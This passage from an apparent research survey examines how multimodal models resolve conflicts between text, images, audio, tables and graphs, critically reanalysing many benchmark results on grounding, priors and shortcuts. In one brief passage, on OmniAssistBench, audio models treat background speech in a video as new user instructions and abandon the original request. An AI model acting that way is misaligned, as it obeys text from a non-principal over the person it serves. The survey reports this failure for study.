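Models also favour words over other sounds when both are in the same recording. Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026), in *One Waveform, Two Stories*, combined environmental recordings with synthetic speech, such as a dog barking while a voice mentions a siren. They asked five open models which environmental sound was present. Accuracy was 25 to 47 points lower when the voice contradicted the sound than when it agreed. Part of that gap exists because a voice that agrees mentions the correct answer, which raises accuracy.

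Speech can also mask the other sound. To rule this out, the researchers played two sounds in full, then a voice that misstated their order. The models still made many errors, so masking is not the full explanation. Text dominance may therefore be partly a preference for words in any form, although ALME shows that written words can override spoken ones.

The way someone speaks can also conflict with their words. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports that when the text conflicted with the speaker's emotional tone, identity or sarcasm, six audio models followed the text 78% of the time on average. On *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts involving emotion, background sounds and speaker identity, the newer Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash in most settings.

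### Sound benchmarks without sound

Removal tests on audio benchmarks give results much like those with images. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that eight models kept 60 to 72% of their scores on three benchmarks without any audio. Among the questions that did need audio, only 3.0 to 4.2% needed the whole clip. Lucky guesses explain only part of the scores models get without audio. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025), models given silent recordings averaged 49.8% on the benchmark MMAU, where guessing would give 25.5%.

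A model can improve on an audio test even when silence replaces the recordings in its training. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) describes further training of Qwen2-Audio by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training with real recordings raised the model's score on MMAU by 14.8 points, and training with silence of the same length raised it by 7.6 points, although the test used real audio. About half of the improvement therefore did not require real recordings in training. The model may have become better at reasoning about the questions or at exploiting clues in them.

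### Three inputs that disagree

Omni-modal models can receive text, an image and a sound that all point to different answers. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, built 1,000 such triplets from examples in which a label, a picture and a sound originally matched. They sorted the examples into six categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, and took each input in a triplet from a different category. They sampled equally from the 20 possible combinations of three categories.

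A triplet might combine the sentence "the bird is squawking" with a picture of a train and the sound of a piano. The model has to choose which of the three labels best describes what the example "is mainly about". The modality selection rate is the share of triplets in which it chooses the label of a given input:

MSR(m) = answers matching input m / all triplets

A model with no preference would choose each input's label about 33% of the time. Eight of the ten models chose the image's label more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image's label in 72% of triplets and the text's in 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text's label in 52% of triplets. No model chose the sound's label in more than about a fifth of triplets, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose it in 1%.

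When the researchers tested the inputs in pairs, all ten models favoured images over either text or sounds, and text over sounds. Two of these models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, favoured the text when all three inputs were present. Adding a sound, which they rarely followed, reversed their choice between the image and the text. The reason is unclear, but the reversal means that a model's preferences among three inputs cannot be inferred from tests of two.

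None of these choices is an error, because the question doesn't specify a source. Its wording may also favour the picture, which could help explain why text wins in many other tests but not here. The models may also seem to neglect sound because the rate counts every triplet, including any in which the model could not have identified the sound by itself. In *Compose and Fuse*, a Qwen model chose the audio's answer most often, which suggests that the neglect also depends on the task.

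### Sounds inferred from the picture

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, make the correct source explicit with questions such as "Is there a cello sound?" They take two music videos with different answers and combine each one's image with each one's audio. For all four combinations, they calculate a margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The numbers in this example are invented:

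| | Audio with cello | Audio without cello |
|---|---|---|
| Image with cello | 3 | 1 |
| Image without cello | 0 | −2 |

Changing the audio shifts the margin by 2, and changing the image shifts it by 3. The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total effect, here 3/(2 + 3), or 0.6. The index should be 0, because the question is only about the sound. Ma and Lin found values near 0.5 for versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and for MiniCPM-o 2.6, so the image influenced the answer about as much as the audio did.

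Further training that rewarded correct answers did not remove the effect. In ordinary videos, a visible cello usually comes with the sound of one, so a model that answers from the picture gets the same reward as one that uses the audio. The theory of joint training predicts this problem with redundant inputs.

Open-ended descriptions show the same influence. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the images and sounds in 500 videos, half of which had a soundtrack from another video. Another language model scored how well the descriptions matched the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 60% on the original videos and 23% on those with swapped soundtracks, although its internal signals still contained much of the information missing from its descriptions.

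An earlier benchmark, *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), tests whether sound affects models' answers about what is visible, and vice versa. It contains 2,136 videos, about half with swapped soundtracks, and 5,302 yes/no questions. Some questions ask whether a visible but silent object is making a sound, and others whether an object that can only be heard is visible. Most of the six models did little better than chance. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to almost every question, so its score of 50% doesn't show which input it used. Most of the models improved when the misleading input was removed, which is better evidence of that input's influence. Without the sound, OneLLM's accuracy on questions about visible objects rose from 53.7% to 76.5%.

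### Muted, swapped and delayed soundtracks

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on videos of accidents, such as falls and crashes, whose sounds are easy to predict from the picture. The researchers muted the soundtrack, replaced it with one from another video, or moved it earlier or later. The table shows how often each model recognised the change.

| Model | Muted | Swapped | Moved in time |
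|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4% | 18.3% | 46.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 19.0% | 4.9% | 13.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 4.2% | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.0% | 37.3% | 1.4% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 54.9% | 15.5% | 20.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2.1% | 15.3% | 9.9% |

Five of the six models described matching sounds in more than 80% of the muted videos, much as the models in the mirage tests described images that were not there. Tests on unedited videos alone would have missed some failures. Qwen3-Omni, for example, judged the timing of every unedited video correctly, but only because it called nearly every video synchronised.

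A model can make good use of a soundtrack when a question requires it and still describe sound that is missing. On *EvaOmni* (2026), a benchmark of questions that draw on both sound and picture, MiMo-V2.5 scored 56.8% with both inputs, 30.0% with the audio alone and 26.8% with the video alone. The same model detected only 2.1% of the muted soundtracks.

*OmniReasoning* (2026) provides stronger evidence that models can combine audio and video. For each of three models, it measures the share of questions the model answers correctly from the audio alone or the video alone. A model that only picked the better input for each question could at best match that share. With both inputs, the models exceeded it by 9.9 to 26.7 percentage points. The questions were new and required both inputs, whereas 44.9 to 68.8% of the questions on four older audio-visual benchmarks could be answered without sound.

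Benchmarks can also contain clues in the video that make the soundtrack look unnecessary. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026) reports results on DAVE, a benchmark in which a model must match a sound with one of four actions. Removing the audio lowered OmniVinci's accuracy only from 44.3% to 41.6%. But the correct action was the longest in 52.5% of the questions, so always choosing the longest would have beaten the model with or without sound.

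Audio can make models perform worse. In one task from *OmniAssistBench* (2026), all four models tested did better without it. With audio, they tended to treat background speech in the video as new instructions from the user and stop following the original request.

### Motion and the order of frames

Most models receive a video as a series of still frames, so they can answer many questions from individual frames without following the motion. Shuffling the frames tests for this because it keeps every picture but removes the order of events. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that shuffling hardly changed models' scores on several common benchmarks. In *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks with shuffled frames.

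This result may be due to the questions, as with removed images. *What Happens When* suggests that the models use learned knowledge of common situations to infer likely events from single frames. That would work for an ordinary cooking scene but not for a video in which the steps happen in an unusual order.

Models can answer some video questions without seeing any frames. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on dementia care, the four models with the best text-only scores got 82 to 85% of the questions right. Adding frames raised none of their scores by more than 0.3 points. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered every clinical safety question correctly from the text, because those questions are about what a caregiver should do in principle. Two models with lower text-only scores, Keye-VL-8B and MiniCPM-V-2.6, gained 12.5 and 6.7 points from the frames.

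*TimeBlind* (2026) uses questions that are hard to answer with these shortcuts. GPT-5 answered 47.3% of them correctly from the text alone, 52.2% with one random frame and 49.6% with shuffled frames, all close to chance. Above-chance accuracy on this benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model uses the order of the frames.

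## Tests with tables, graphs, charts and numbers

Data-to-text generation means writing prose from structured data, such as a match report from a table of scores. It helps researchers study grounding because they can list the facts in a table and check the text against each one, which is harder with a photograph.

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset with more than 120,000 training examples. In each one, the model has to write a sentence about a few highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. The target sentences also come from Wikipedia, but annotators removed whatever the table did not support. For example, they cut the mention of a German under-23 title from a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker because the title was not in her table. The edited sentence says only that she competed at the 1995 World Championships, individually and in the relay.

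Researchers count a text as faithful only if the data support it, so the deleted claim is unfaithful even though it may well be true. They call fluent but unfaithful text a hallucination. Parikh and colleagues found that models often hallucinated even after training on the cleaned sentences, so unsupported claims in the target sentences cannot be the only cause.

WebNLG, another widely used dataset, pairs small knowledge graphs with texts that annotators wrote to express every fact in the graph, so a model does not have to choose what to include. Mahapatra and Garain (2024) fine-tuned 12 language models on WebNLG and four other datasets in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*. Larger models wrote more readable and informative text but were sometimes less faithful to the data. The models came from older families, such as T5 and Llama 2, so the trend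 may not hold for current ones.

### Checking a text against a table

Standard metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. They work badly when the reference contains information that the table lacks. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues found that this is true of 62% of the references in WikiBio, a dataset of short biographies. They proposed PARENT, a metric that compares the generated text with both the reference and the table.

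One of their examples is the drummer Michael Dahlquist, whose table gives his birthplace as Seattle, Washington, but does not name his band. The reference ends with "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". Two generated sentences end differently:

- A: "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead"
- B: "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington"

Ending A is false, and the table supports ending B. Yet six of the nine words in A appear in the reference, as do four of the six in B, so both have a precision of 67%. PARENT also gives credit for words that appear in the table, so "Washington" counts and B rises to five out of six, or 83%. "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" appear in neither the reference nor the table, so A stays at 67%.

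The same calculation works for sequences of several words. For sequences g of length n,

precisionₙ = Σ c(g) · [r(g) + (1 − r(g)) · w(g)] / Σ c(g)

where c(g) is the number of times g occurs in the generated text, r(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches, and w(g) is, in the simplest version, the share of the words in g that appear in the table. PARENT averages the precision over lengths of one to four words. It combines this with a measure of recall, which rewards covering the table and mostly ignores the parts of the reference that the table does not support. For the full sentences, BLEU ranks A above B (0.79 to 0.73), while PARENT ranks B above A (0.84 to 0.76).

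Word matching can give credit to false sentences. A sentence saying that Dahlquist was born in Skokie would get credit for "Skokie", although the table lists it as the place where he died. A high score also does not show that the model used the table, because a model trained on Dahlquist's biography could generate a faithful sentence without it.

### Data that contradict what the model knows

Researchers can test whether a model is using the data or its memory by changing the facts in the data. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes three versions of each graph. The factual version has real names, the fictional version has invented ones, and the counterfactual version replaces each name with another real one of the same type. A model that restores the real facts when describing a counterfactual graph is relying on its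 memory.

Random replacement can also produce data that violates common sense. In one counterfactual graph, a person born in 1975 took part in a sporting event in 1970. A model that omits or corrects this claim is unfaithful to the data, but it may be relying on general knowledge about birth dates rather than memory of a particular person.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) applied the idea to obituaries. GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries from data that were sometimes counterfactual, then answered a question about each field using only the obituary. This test can distinguish facts the obituary omits from facts it gets wrong, and it would catch the error about Skokie. But the same model wrote and checked the text, so its prior could have affected both steps.

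### Prose against tables and knowledge graphs

*Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's choice between two contradictory claims depends on the format of the evidence. The researchers took 4,000 factual claims, each with three counterclaims, and a prose passage supporting every claim and counterclaim. GPT-4o-mini converted some of the passages into tables, knowledge graphs or infoboxes, the boxes of labelled facts in Wikipedia articles. For example, a model might read a graph in which a politician is a member of the European Parliament and a passage in which she is a provincial deputy in Barcelona. To limit the effect of the model's prior knowledge, the researchers dropped a question if the model gave the factual answer from memory in any of 16 attempts.

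The dual coverage rate is the share of answers that mention both claims. The format preference ratio is the share of the remaining answers that follow one format rather than the other, and it works like the text dominance ratio in the speech tests.

The table gives this ratio for the ten models, calculated from the paper's answer counts. A value above 50% means the model favoured the format named first.

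| Model | Graph over prose | Table over prose | Infobox over prose | Graph over table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 28% | 29% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 25% | 25% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 26% | 26% | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56% | 26% | 31% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 34% | 36% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 24% | 17% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 28% | 24% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 29% | 32% | 50% |
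| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 27% | 34% | 66% |
| GLM-4-9B | 43% | 26% | 32% | 61% |

All ten models favoured prose over tables and infoboxes, but five favoured graphs over prose. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that models prefer formats rich in meaning, such as prose and graphs, to formats with a visual layout.

The amount of content may better explain the advantage of graphs. GPT-4o-mini had no limit on how many facts it could include when it converted a passage. In the paper's examples, the table has one row of four cells, while the graph has ten statements, two of which make the disputed claim in different words. When a separate test used the same facts in every format, prose beat the other three, and tables did better than graphs. On average, models followed the table 40% of the time, the graph 34% and the infobox 24%.

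Models followed graphs much more often when the graphs contained more facts. Given a choice between a graph and prose, Qwen3-14B followed the graph 35% of the time when it had four statements, 45% when it had eight, and 52% when it had twelve. None of the ten models favoured a four-statement graph over prose, and only the four Qwen3 models favoured a twelve-statement one. Models also followed tables more often when the tables had more entries, but they still favoured prose.

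Damaged formatting mattered less than the paper suggests. The researchers randomly replaced brackets, colons and separators, with a probability of up to 90%, and report a sharp fall in the preference for structured data. But for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and three of the Qwen3 models, the preference for any format over prose fell by no more than 7 percentage points.

Models were also less likely to mention both claims when the formats differed. The dual coverage rate was 3 to 24% with mixed formats, depending on the model, and 11 to 44% with two passages of prose. It was also higher when both sources were tables or both were graphs than when the formats were mixed, so the models were not simply ignoring structured data. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan found a similar gap between images and text, but in this test both sources reached the model as ordinary text tokens, so such a gap can arise without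 an image encoder.

### Prose against numbers

In the format tests, both sources stated an answer, but with a series of measurements the model has to work out what the numbers imply. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of risk readings, taken once a minute, and a written summary without any readings. The models had to predict whether the risk would be above or below 0.5 a minute later. The researchers generated 2,000 cases in each of four settings, and in every case one source pointed to the right answer and the other to the wrong one.

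All seven models were highly accurate when given only the correct source. When the numbers and the summary disagreed, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, while Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B leaned towards the summary. Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced. Some of the larger Qwen3 models scored below 50% when the summary was right, which Carletti and colleagues treat as a systematic bias. The low scores do show a preference, but nothing in these prompts indicated which source was right. A model that always followed the numbers would score 0% whenever the summary was right.

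*TimeSense* argues that training on written answers can teach a model to neglect a time series. The Qwen3 result does not contradict this, because the argument concerns models trained specifically on questions about time series.

In the second setting, the sources covered different periods and the more recent one was always right. For example, a patient's readings rose from 0.74 to 0.96 between 14:02 and 14:09, but a summary of 14:26 to 14:33 gave the risk as low, so the right prediction for 14:34 was "low". Models favoured the more recent source much more consistently than they favoured either kind of source in the first setting.

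Models did worse when one source was marked as unreliable. The researchers either replaced half the readings with "nan" (a missing value) or added a note that the summary came from partially corrupted data. But missing readings do not make the remaining ones wrong. In one example, the four surviving readings were 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, while the summary said the risk was high. The benchmark's correct answer is "high", although a careful person might trust the readings instead. The test is therefore weak evidence that models handle unreliable data badly.

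The largest errors occurred when the model received a simulated forecasting tool's prediction, which was always wrong, along with either the readings or the summary. Qwen3 and Gemma often had close to zero accuracy when the prediction came last, while Llama and Mistral were much less affected. The readings gave good reason to doubt this tool, although trusting a forecasting tool can be sensible. Its predictions usually implied a jump of around half the scale in one minute, about ten times the typical change between readings.

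The source that came last generally had more influence, especially if it was the summary. Changing the order of the answer options or swapping the meanings of "A" and "B" shifted Qwen3-4B's accuracy on conflicts by 20 points on average, compared with 5 to 6 points for Qwen3-14B. Some of the smaller models' apparent preferences may therefore depend on the layout of the prompt.

### Knowledge graphs against documents

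Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false source harms a model's answers in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. Their benchmark, ConflictQA, has 802 questions that can be answered from either a graph or a text alone, and 430 that require both. They used GPT-4o to help create false versions of each source. In one case, the graph correctly gives New York City as the place where Richard Nixon died, while a long text about Los Angeles gives Los Angeles.

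The researchers tested 12 models, three of which were designed to reason before answering. The prompt warned that the sources might conflict. Exact match, the main measure here, is the share of questions for which a model gives all the right answers and no wrong ones. The table shows the relative loss, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% loss.

| Model | Either source enough, false graph | Either source enough, false text | Both needed, false graph | Both needed, false text |
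|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 31% | 78% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59% | 39% | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 45% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 41% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 38% | 49% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 58% | 49% | 33% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 59% | 39% | 20% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 56% | 40% | 22% | 35% |

When either the graph or the text was enough, false graphs did more harm than false text to all 12 models. When both were needed, false text did more harm to the three reasoning models (the last three rows). Zhao and colleagues say that false graphs still did more harm to the other nine, but their figures are mixed. By relative loss of exact match, false graphs did more harm to four of the nine and false text to five. By loss in percentage points, false text did more harm to seven of the nine.

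A model can score low on exact match without following the false source. GPT-4o answered the Nixon question with both cities, which exact match counts as wrong. The paper also reports F1, which gives partial credit and would score this answer 0.67. When the graph was false and either source could answer the question, GPT-4o scored 33% on exact match but 54% on F1, so some of its failures were probably answers like this. Since the prompt gave no reason to trust either source more, naming both cities was arguably the best reply unless the model already knew where Nixon died. ConflictQA therefore rewards correct prior knowledge, which Liu, Xu and colleagues tried to exclude.

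Reasoning step by step seems to make models favour text. When asked to reason, GPT-4o chose Los Angeles because the text gave more detail. Asking models to reason improved exact match for 11 of the 12 models when the graph was false, but made weaker models such as Qwen3-8B more likely to accept false text. On questions that needed both sources, false graphs hurt the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 less than the other version, and false text hurt it more.

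### When structured data wins

A preference for graphs or numbers does not extend to all structured data. The Qwen3 models favoured numbers over summaries and long graphs over prose, but they favoured prose over tables about three times out of four. Llama and Mistral models leaned towards prose in both of those studies. In ConflictQA, however, false graphs cut the exact-match score of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters by 79%, while false text cut it by only 28%. Model family therefore does not reliably predict the preference either.

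The amount of content cannot fully explain which format models favour. In ConflictQA, graphs with fewer than two statements on average misled models more than texts of several hundred tokens did, whereas in *Format as a Prior* four statements were not enough to outweigh prose. A likely reason is how prominent the answer is in each source. ConflictQA's true texts are introductions to Wikipedia articles, sometimes with the relevant fact added, so that fact can be a small detail in an article about a city. The passages in *Format as a Prior* often support the disputed claim from beginning to end. Neither study varied prominence separately, so this explanation remains untested.

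### Charts with edited data

When a model answers a question about a published chart, it may remember the answer instead of reading the values off the image. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) test for this by changing the data and keeping the question. They convert each chart into plotting code, redraw it with the original data as a control, and generate ten variants with different data. Code calculates the right answer for each variant.

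The study tested 15 models on 440 questions from three benchmarks. ChartQA has mostly conventional charts, CharXiv has scientific figures, and ChartMuseum has more varied designs. For each model, the table covers only the questions it answered correctly on the original chart. A wrong answer on a variant of the chart is called stale if it repeats the model's original answer.

| Benchmark | Models | Correct | Stale | Other wrong answer |
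|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 14.9% | 37.8% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 15.8% | 43.2% |

Most wrong answers were new, so the models usually responded to the change but misread the chart or reasoned badly. Stale answers were common enough on the harder benchmarks to suggest that models sometimes relied on memory or a prior. This could happen more often than the results show, because the right answer stays the same in some variants and a model that repeats its old answer is then marked correct.

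Many of the failures were not caused by the new data. On ChartMuseum, models that had answered the original correctly failed on about 49% of the variants, but they also failed on 22% of the control charts, which were redrawn with the same data. Some of the original successes were probably lucky, and small differences in appearance may also have affected the answers.

One ChartMuseum question uses a chart of the ages at which people do various activities and asks for the longest-lasting "time waster". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Watching TV", which was correct for the original. It gave the same answer for a variant where it was wrong, again describing TV as lasting from early childhood to age 32. Memory of the chart could explain this, but so could everyday knowledge about television or a misreading of two bars of similar length.

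To look for memory more generally, Jiang and colleagues compared the explanations that three models gave for the original and the variant. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how much the second explanation reused claims from the first. Explanations for stale answers averaged 86 to 89, and those for other wrong answers averaged 58 to 66. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since two explanations for the same answer will tend to make similar claims.

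Models adapted best when the chart printed the relevant values or labels as text, and worst when they had to compare shapes or lengths. But the variants often change many values at once, so some are harder to read than the original. Smaller edits would reduce this problem. *Learning More from Less* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to produce training data, for example by lowering a single bar so that the answer to "Which bar is higher?" changes from A to B.

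## Scenes that contradict common sense

A model can make errors in generated text because it lacks everyday knowledge or because it relies on that knowledge too heavily. If it lacks the knowledge, it may write that a bus is sitting on a bench. Adding other modalities can help with this problem, because pictures contain facts that people rarely write down. A model that relies too heavily on everyday knowledge may report that a dog has four legs when the picture shows five, because it follows its prior instead of the picture.

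### Facts that people leave out of text

People rarely write that bananas are yellow, but they often write about murders and spaceships. Researchers call this reporting bias. Because of it, a model trained only on text learns a distorted version of ordinary life. In *Retrieve, Caption, Generate*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures could compensate for this bias.

They used CommonGen, a task in which a model receives three to five words and has to write a sentence about an everyday scene that uses all of them. BART and T5, two text-only models of the time, often failed. From "cow", "horse" and "lasso", one of them wrote "A cow is lassoing a horse." The method that Feng and colleagues proposed, VisCTG, adds information from pictures in four steps:

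1. It searches Google Images for the input words and takes up to 30 pictures.
2. A captioning model describes each picture.
3. It ranks the captions by how many of the input words they contain.
4. It appends the best captions to the input words, and BART or T5 learns to turn the combined text into a sentence like those people wrote.

Given the words "bench", "bus", "wait" and "sit", the smaller T5 model wrote "A bus sits on a bench." When it was also given captions such as "a man sitting on a bench with a book", it wrote "A man sits on a bench waiting for a bus."

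The larger BART model gained the most. Crowdworkers preferred the sentences it wrote with captions in 62% of comparisons and those it wrote without them in 18%. Its score on SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations in a sentence with those in human references, rose from 31.9 to 34.6. The larger T5 model, which was the best without captions, improved only from 33.9 to 34.6, and several of its gains on other metrics were small enough to be due to chance.

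It is less clear whether the gains came from everyday knowledge. A linguist compared 50 pairs of BART sentences and judged the version with captions more plausible in 32% of them, the version without captions more plausible in none, and the rest equal. The linguist judged the version with captions more fluent in 56% of pairs and less fluent in 12%. Captions are complete sentences with a sensible subject, so they helped partly by serving as a grammatical template. They were also only slightly better than other sources. On CommonGen's hidden test set, BART with captions had a SPICE score of 30.0, compared with 29.6 for each of two BART models that used text corpora or knowledge graphs.

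The captions sometimes made the output worse. Given the words "bag", "put", "apple", "tree" and "pick", the smaller BART model generated a reasonable sentence about a man picking apples. When it was also given captions about apples on trees, it generated "A man puts a bag of apples on a tree."

### Why training on images may not be enough

VisCTG looks up pictures for each sentence. Training a model on images and captions, which might seem simpler, may not supply the same knowledge, because captions also leave things out. In the supplement to *Improving Commonsense in Vision-Language Models via Knowledge Graph Riddles* (2023), ChatGPT rated 1,000 sentences from each of five sources from 0 to 10 for how much commonsense information they contained. The large caption datasets COCO and CC12M scored 5.25 and 4.91, compared with 6.82 for web text, 7.53 for Wikipedia and 8.26 for ConceptNet, a knowledge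 graph of everyday facts. The captions mostly named visible things, such as "street" and "table". The other sources used more verbs such as "want" and "happen", which describe how things are related.

These ratings cover only the captions, and they may be higher for sentences that state a general rule. "A man sitting on a bench with a book" states no rule, but it was enough to correct the sentence about the bus. Captions can therefore be useful for CommonGen even if they are a poor source of stated knowledge. They also limit what a model learns from the pictures. If the captions of dog photographs never mention legs, training on them does not directly reward a model for counting legs.

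A model that has learned what something looks like may still be unable to describe it in words, which Aerni and colleagues call modal aphasia. ChatGPT-5 had learned what the film posters it drew look like, but it made errors when describing them in writing. About three quarters of these errors were invented or wrong details, although the prompt asked for accuracy over completeness. For example, it described Harry Potter holding a wand on a poster where he holds a sword. Most people would expect a wand, so the description may have followed a prior, but the experiment did not test this.

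ChatGPT-5's training data are not public, so Aerni and colleagues repeated the test with two open models that can both draw and write, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They fine-tuned both models on 600 synthetic portraits, each with an invented name and its own combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories, updating only the language model's weights. When given a name, the models drew faces with mostly correct features. When asked multiple-choice questions about the same features, they were about a third as accurate and barely better than guessing.

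The fine-tuning trained the model only to produce pictures. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge learned for drawing did not transfer to writing by itself. It did not test whether some training on descriptions would have fixed this. VisCTG avoids the problem by turning pictures into text before the generator uses them.

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

The opposite problem appears when a picture breaks a familiar rule. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made one change to well-known subjects, such as adding a stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests had put the false expectation into the question, so it was unclear whether the picture or the wording had misled the model.

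The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on the main test.

| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | An altered element, such as an extra stripe | 6.1% |
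| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.9% |

Average accuracy over the seven subjects is 17%, and about 76% of the answers matched the one common sense would suggest. The 17% overstates how well the models counted, because the illusions come with yes/no questions, on which guessing is right half the time, and half of the illusions are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11%.

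Some of the errors probably reflect weak perception. Counting the lines on a Go board is hard even without a misleading expectation, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. Weak perception is a less likely explanation for the errors on animals, because Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders and it counted legs with 95% accuracy. But the five models in the main test are proprietary, so those encoders must have come from other models.

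The patterned grids also show that a model's expectations can come from the rest of the picture as well as from training. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could have known the right pattern in advance. When models miscounted the shapes in the odd cell, 56% of their wrong answers matched the number suggested by the surrounding cells.

Removing the background or replacing it with a very different one raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Expected answers fell about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the answers that no longer followed the expectation were still wrong. The background evidently triggers the prior, but the models still count poorly without it.

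Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias comes from text. But a label could also make the subject easier to recognise, which would strengthen a prior learned from pictures just as much.

On the questions with data on reasoning length, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models used more reasoning tokens, then declined. This is only a correlation, and models may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them.

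### Newer models and smaller counts

Researchers published several similar benchmarks in 2026. One of them, *CDH-Bench* (2026), uses the term "commonsense-driven hallucination" for when a model describes what is usual instead of what the picture shows. It reports that even frontier models are much less accurate on unusual pictures, and that larger models do not reliably avoid this drop.

The clearest results on newer models come from Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. They kept most counts small so that counting would be easy, and gave each question four options, including the usual number. People saw each picture for a few seconds, and the majority answer among 25 of them was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5%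 of the altered ones.

Without reasoning, the 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better than Claude on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. Turning reasoning on for four smaller or open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. The researchers did not try this with the two proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

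The wrong answers suggest that the models relied on a prior about how many parts things usually have. The usual number made up 77% of their errors, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, such as a dog with three legs, and for 22 to 36% of those with parts added.

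The average is higher on *CounterCount* than on Vo and colleagues' test, but this is not evidence of progress. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and many of the changes in *CounterCount* are more conspicuous, such as a giraffe with five heads.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the prior. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the prior did not depend on the name. Blurring everything except the counted parts made the subject harder to recognise and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by the same amount, to 53.8%, still far below the human score.

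These results make "text dominance" a doubtful name for the problem. The picture triggered the models' usual answer, and nothing in the prompt gave the usual count. The prior may have come from text, from the thousands of ordinary dogs in the training pictures, or from both. The failure is still an imbalance, because the model relies too heavily on its prior even when the picture is clear, but it differs from following a false caption.

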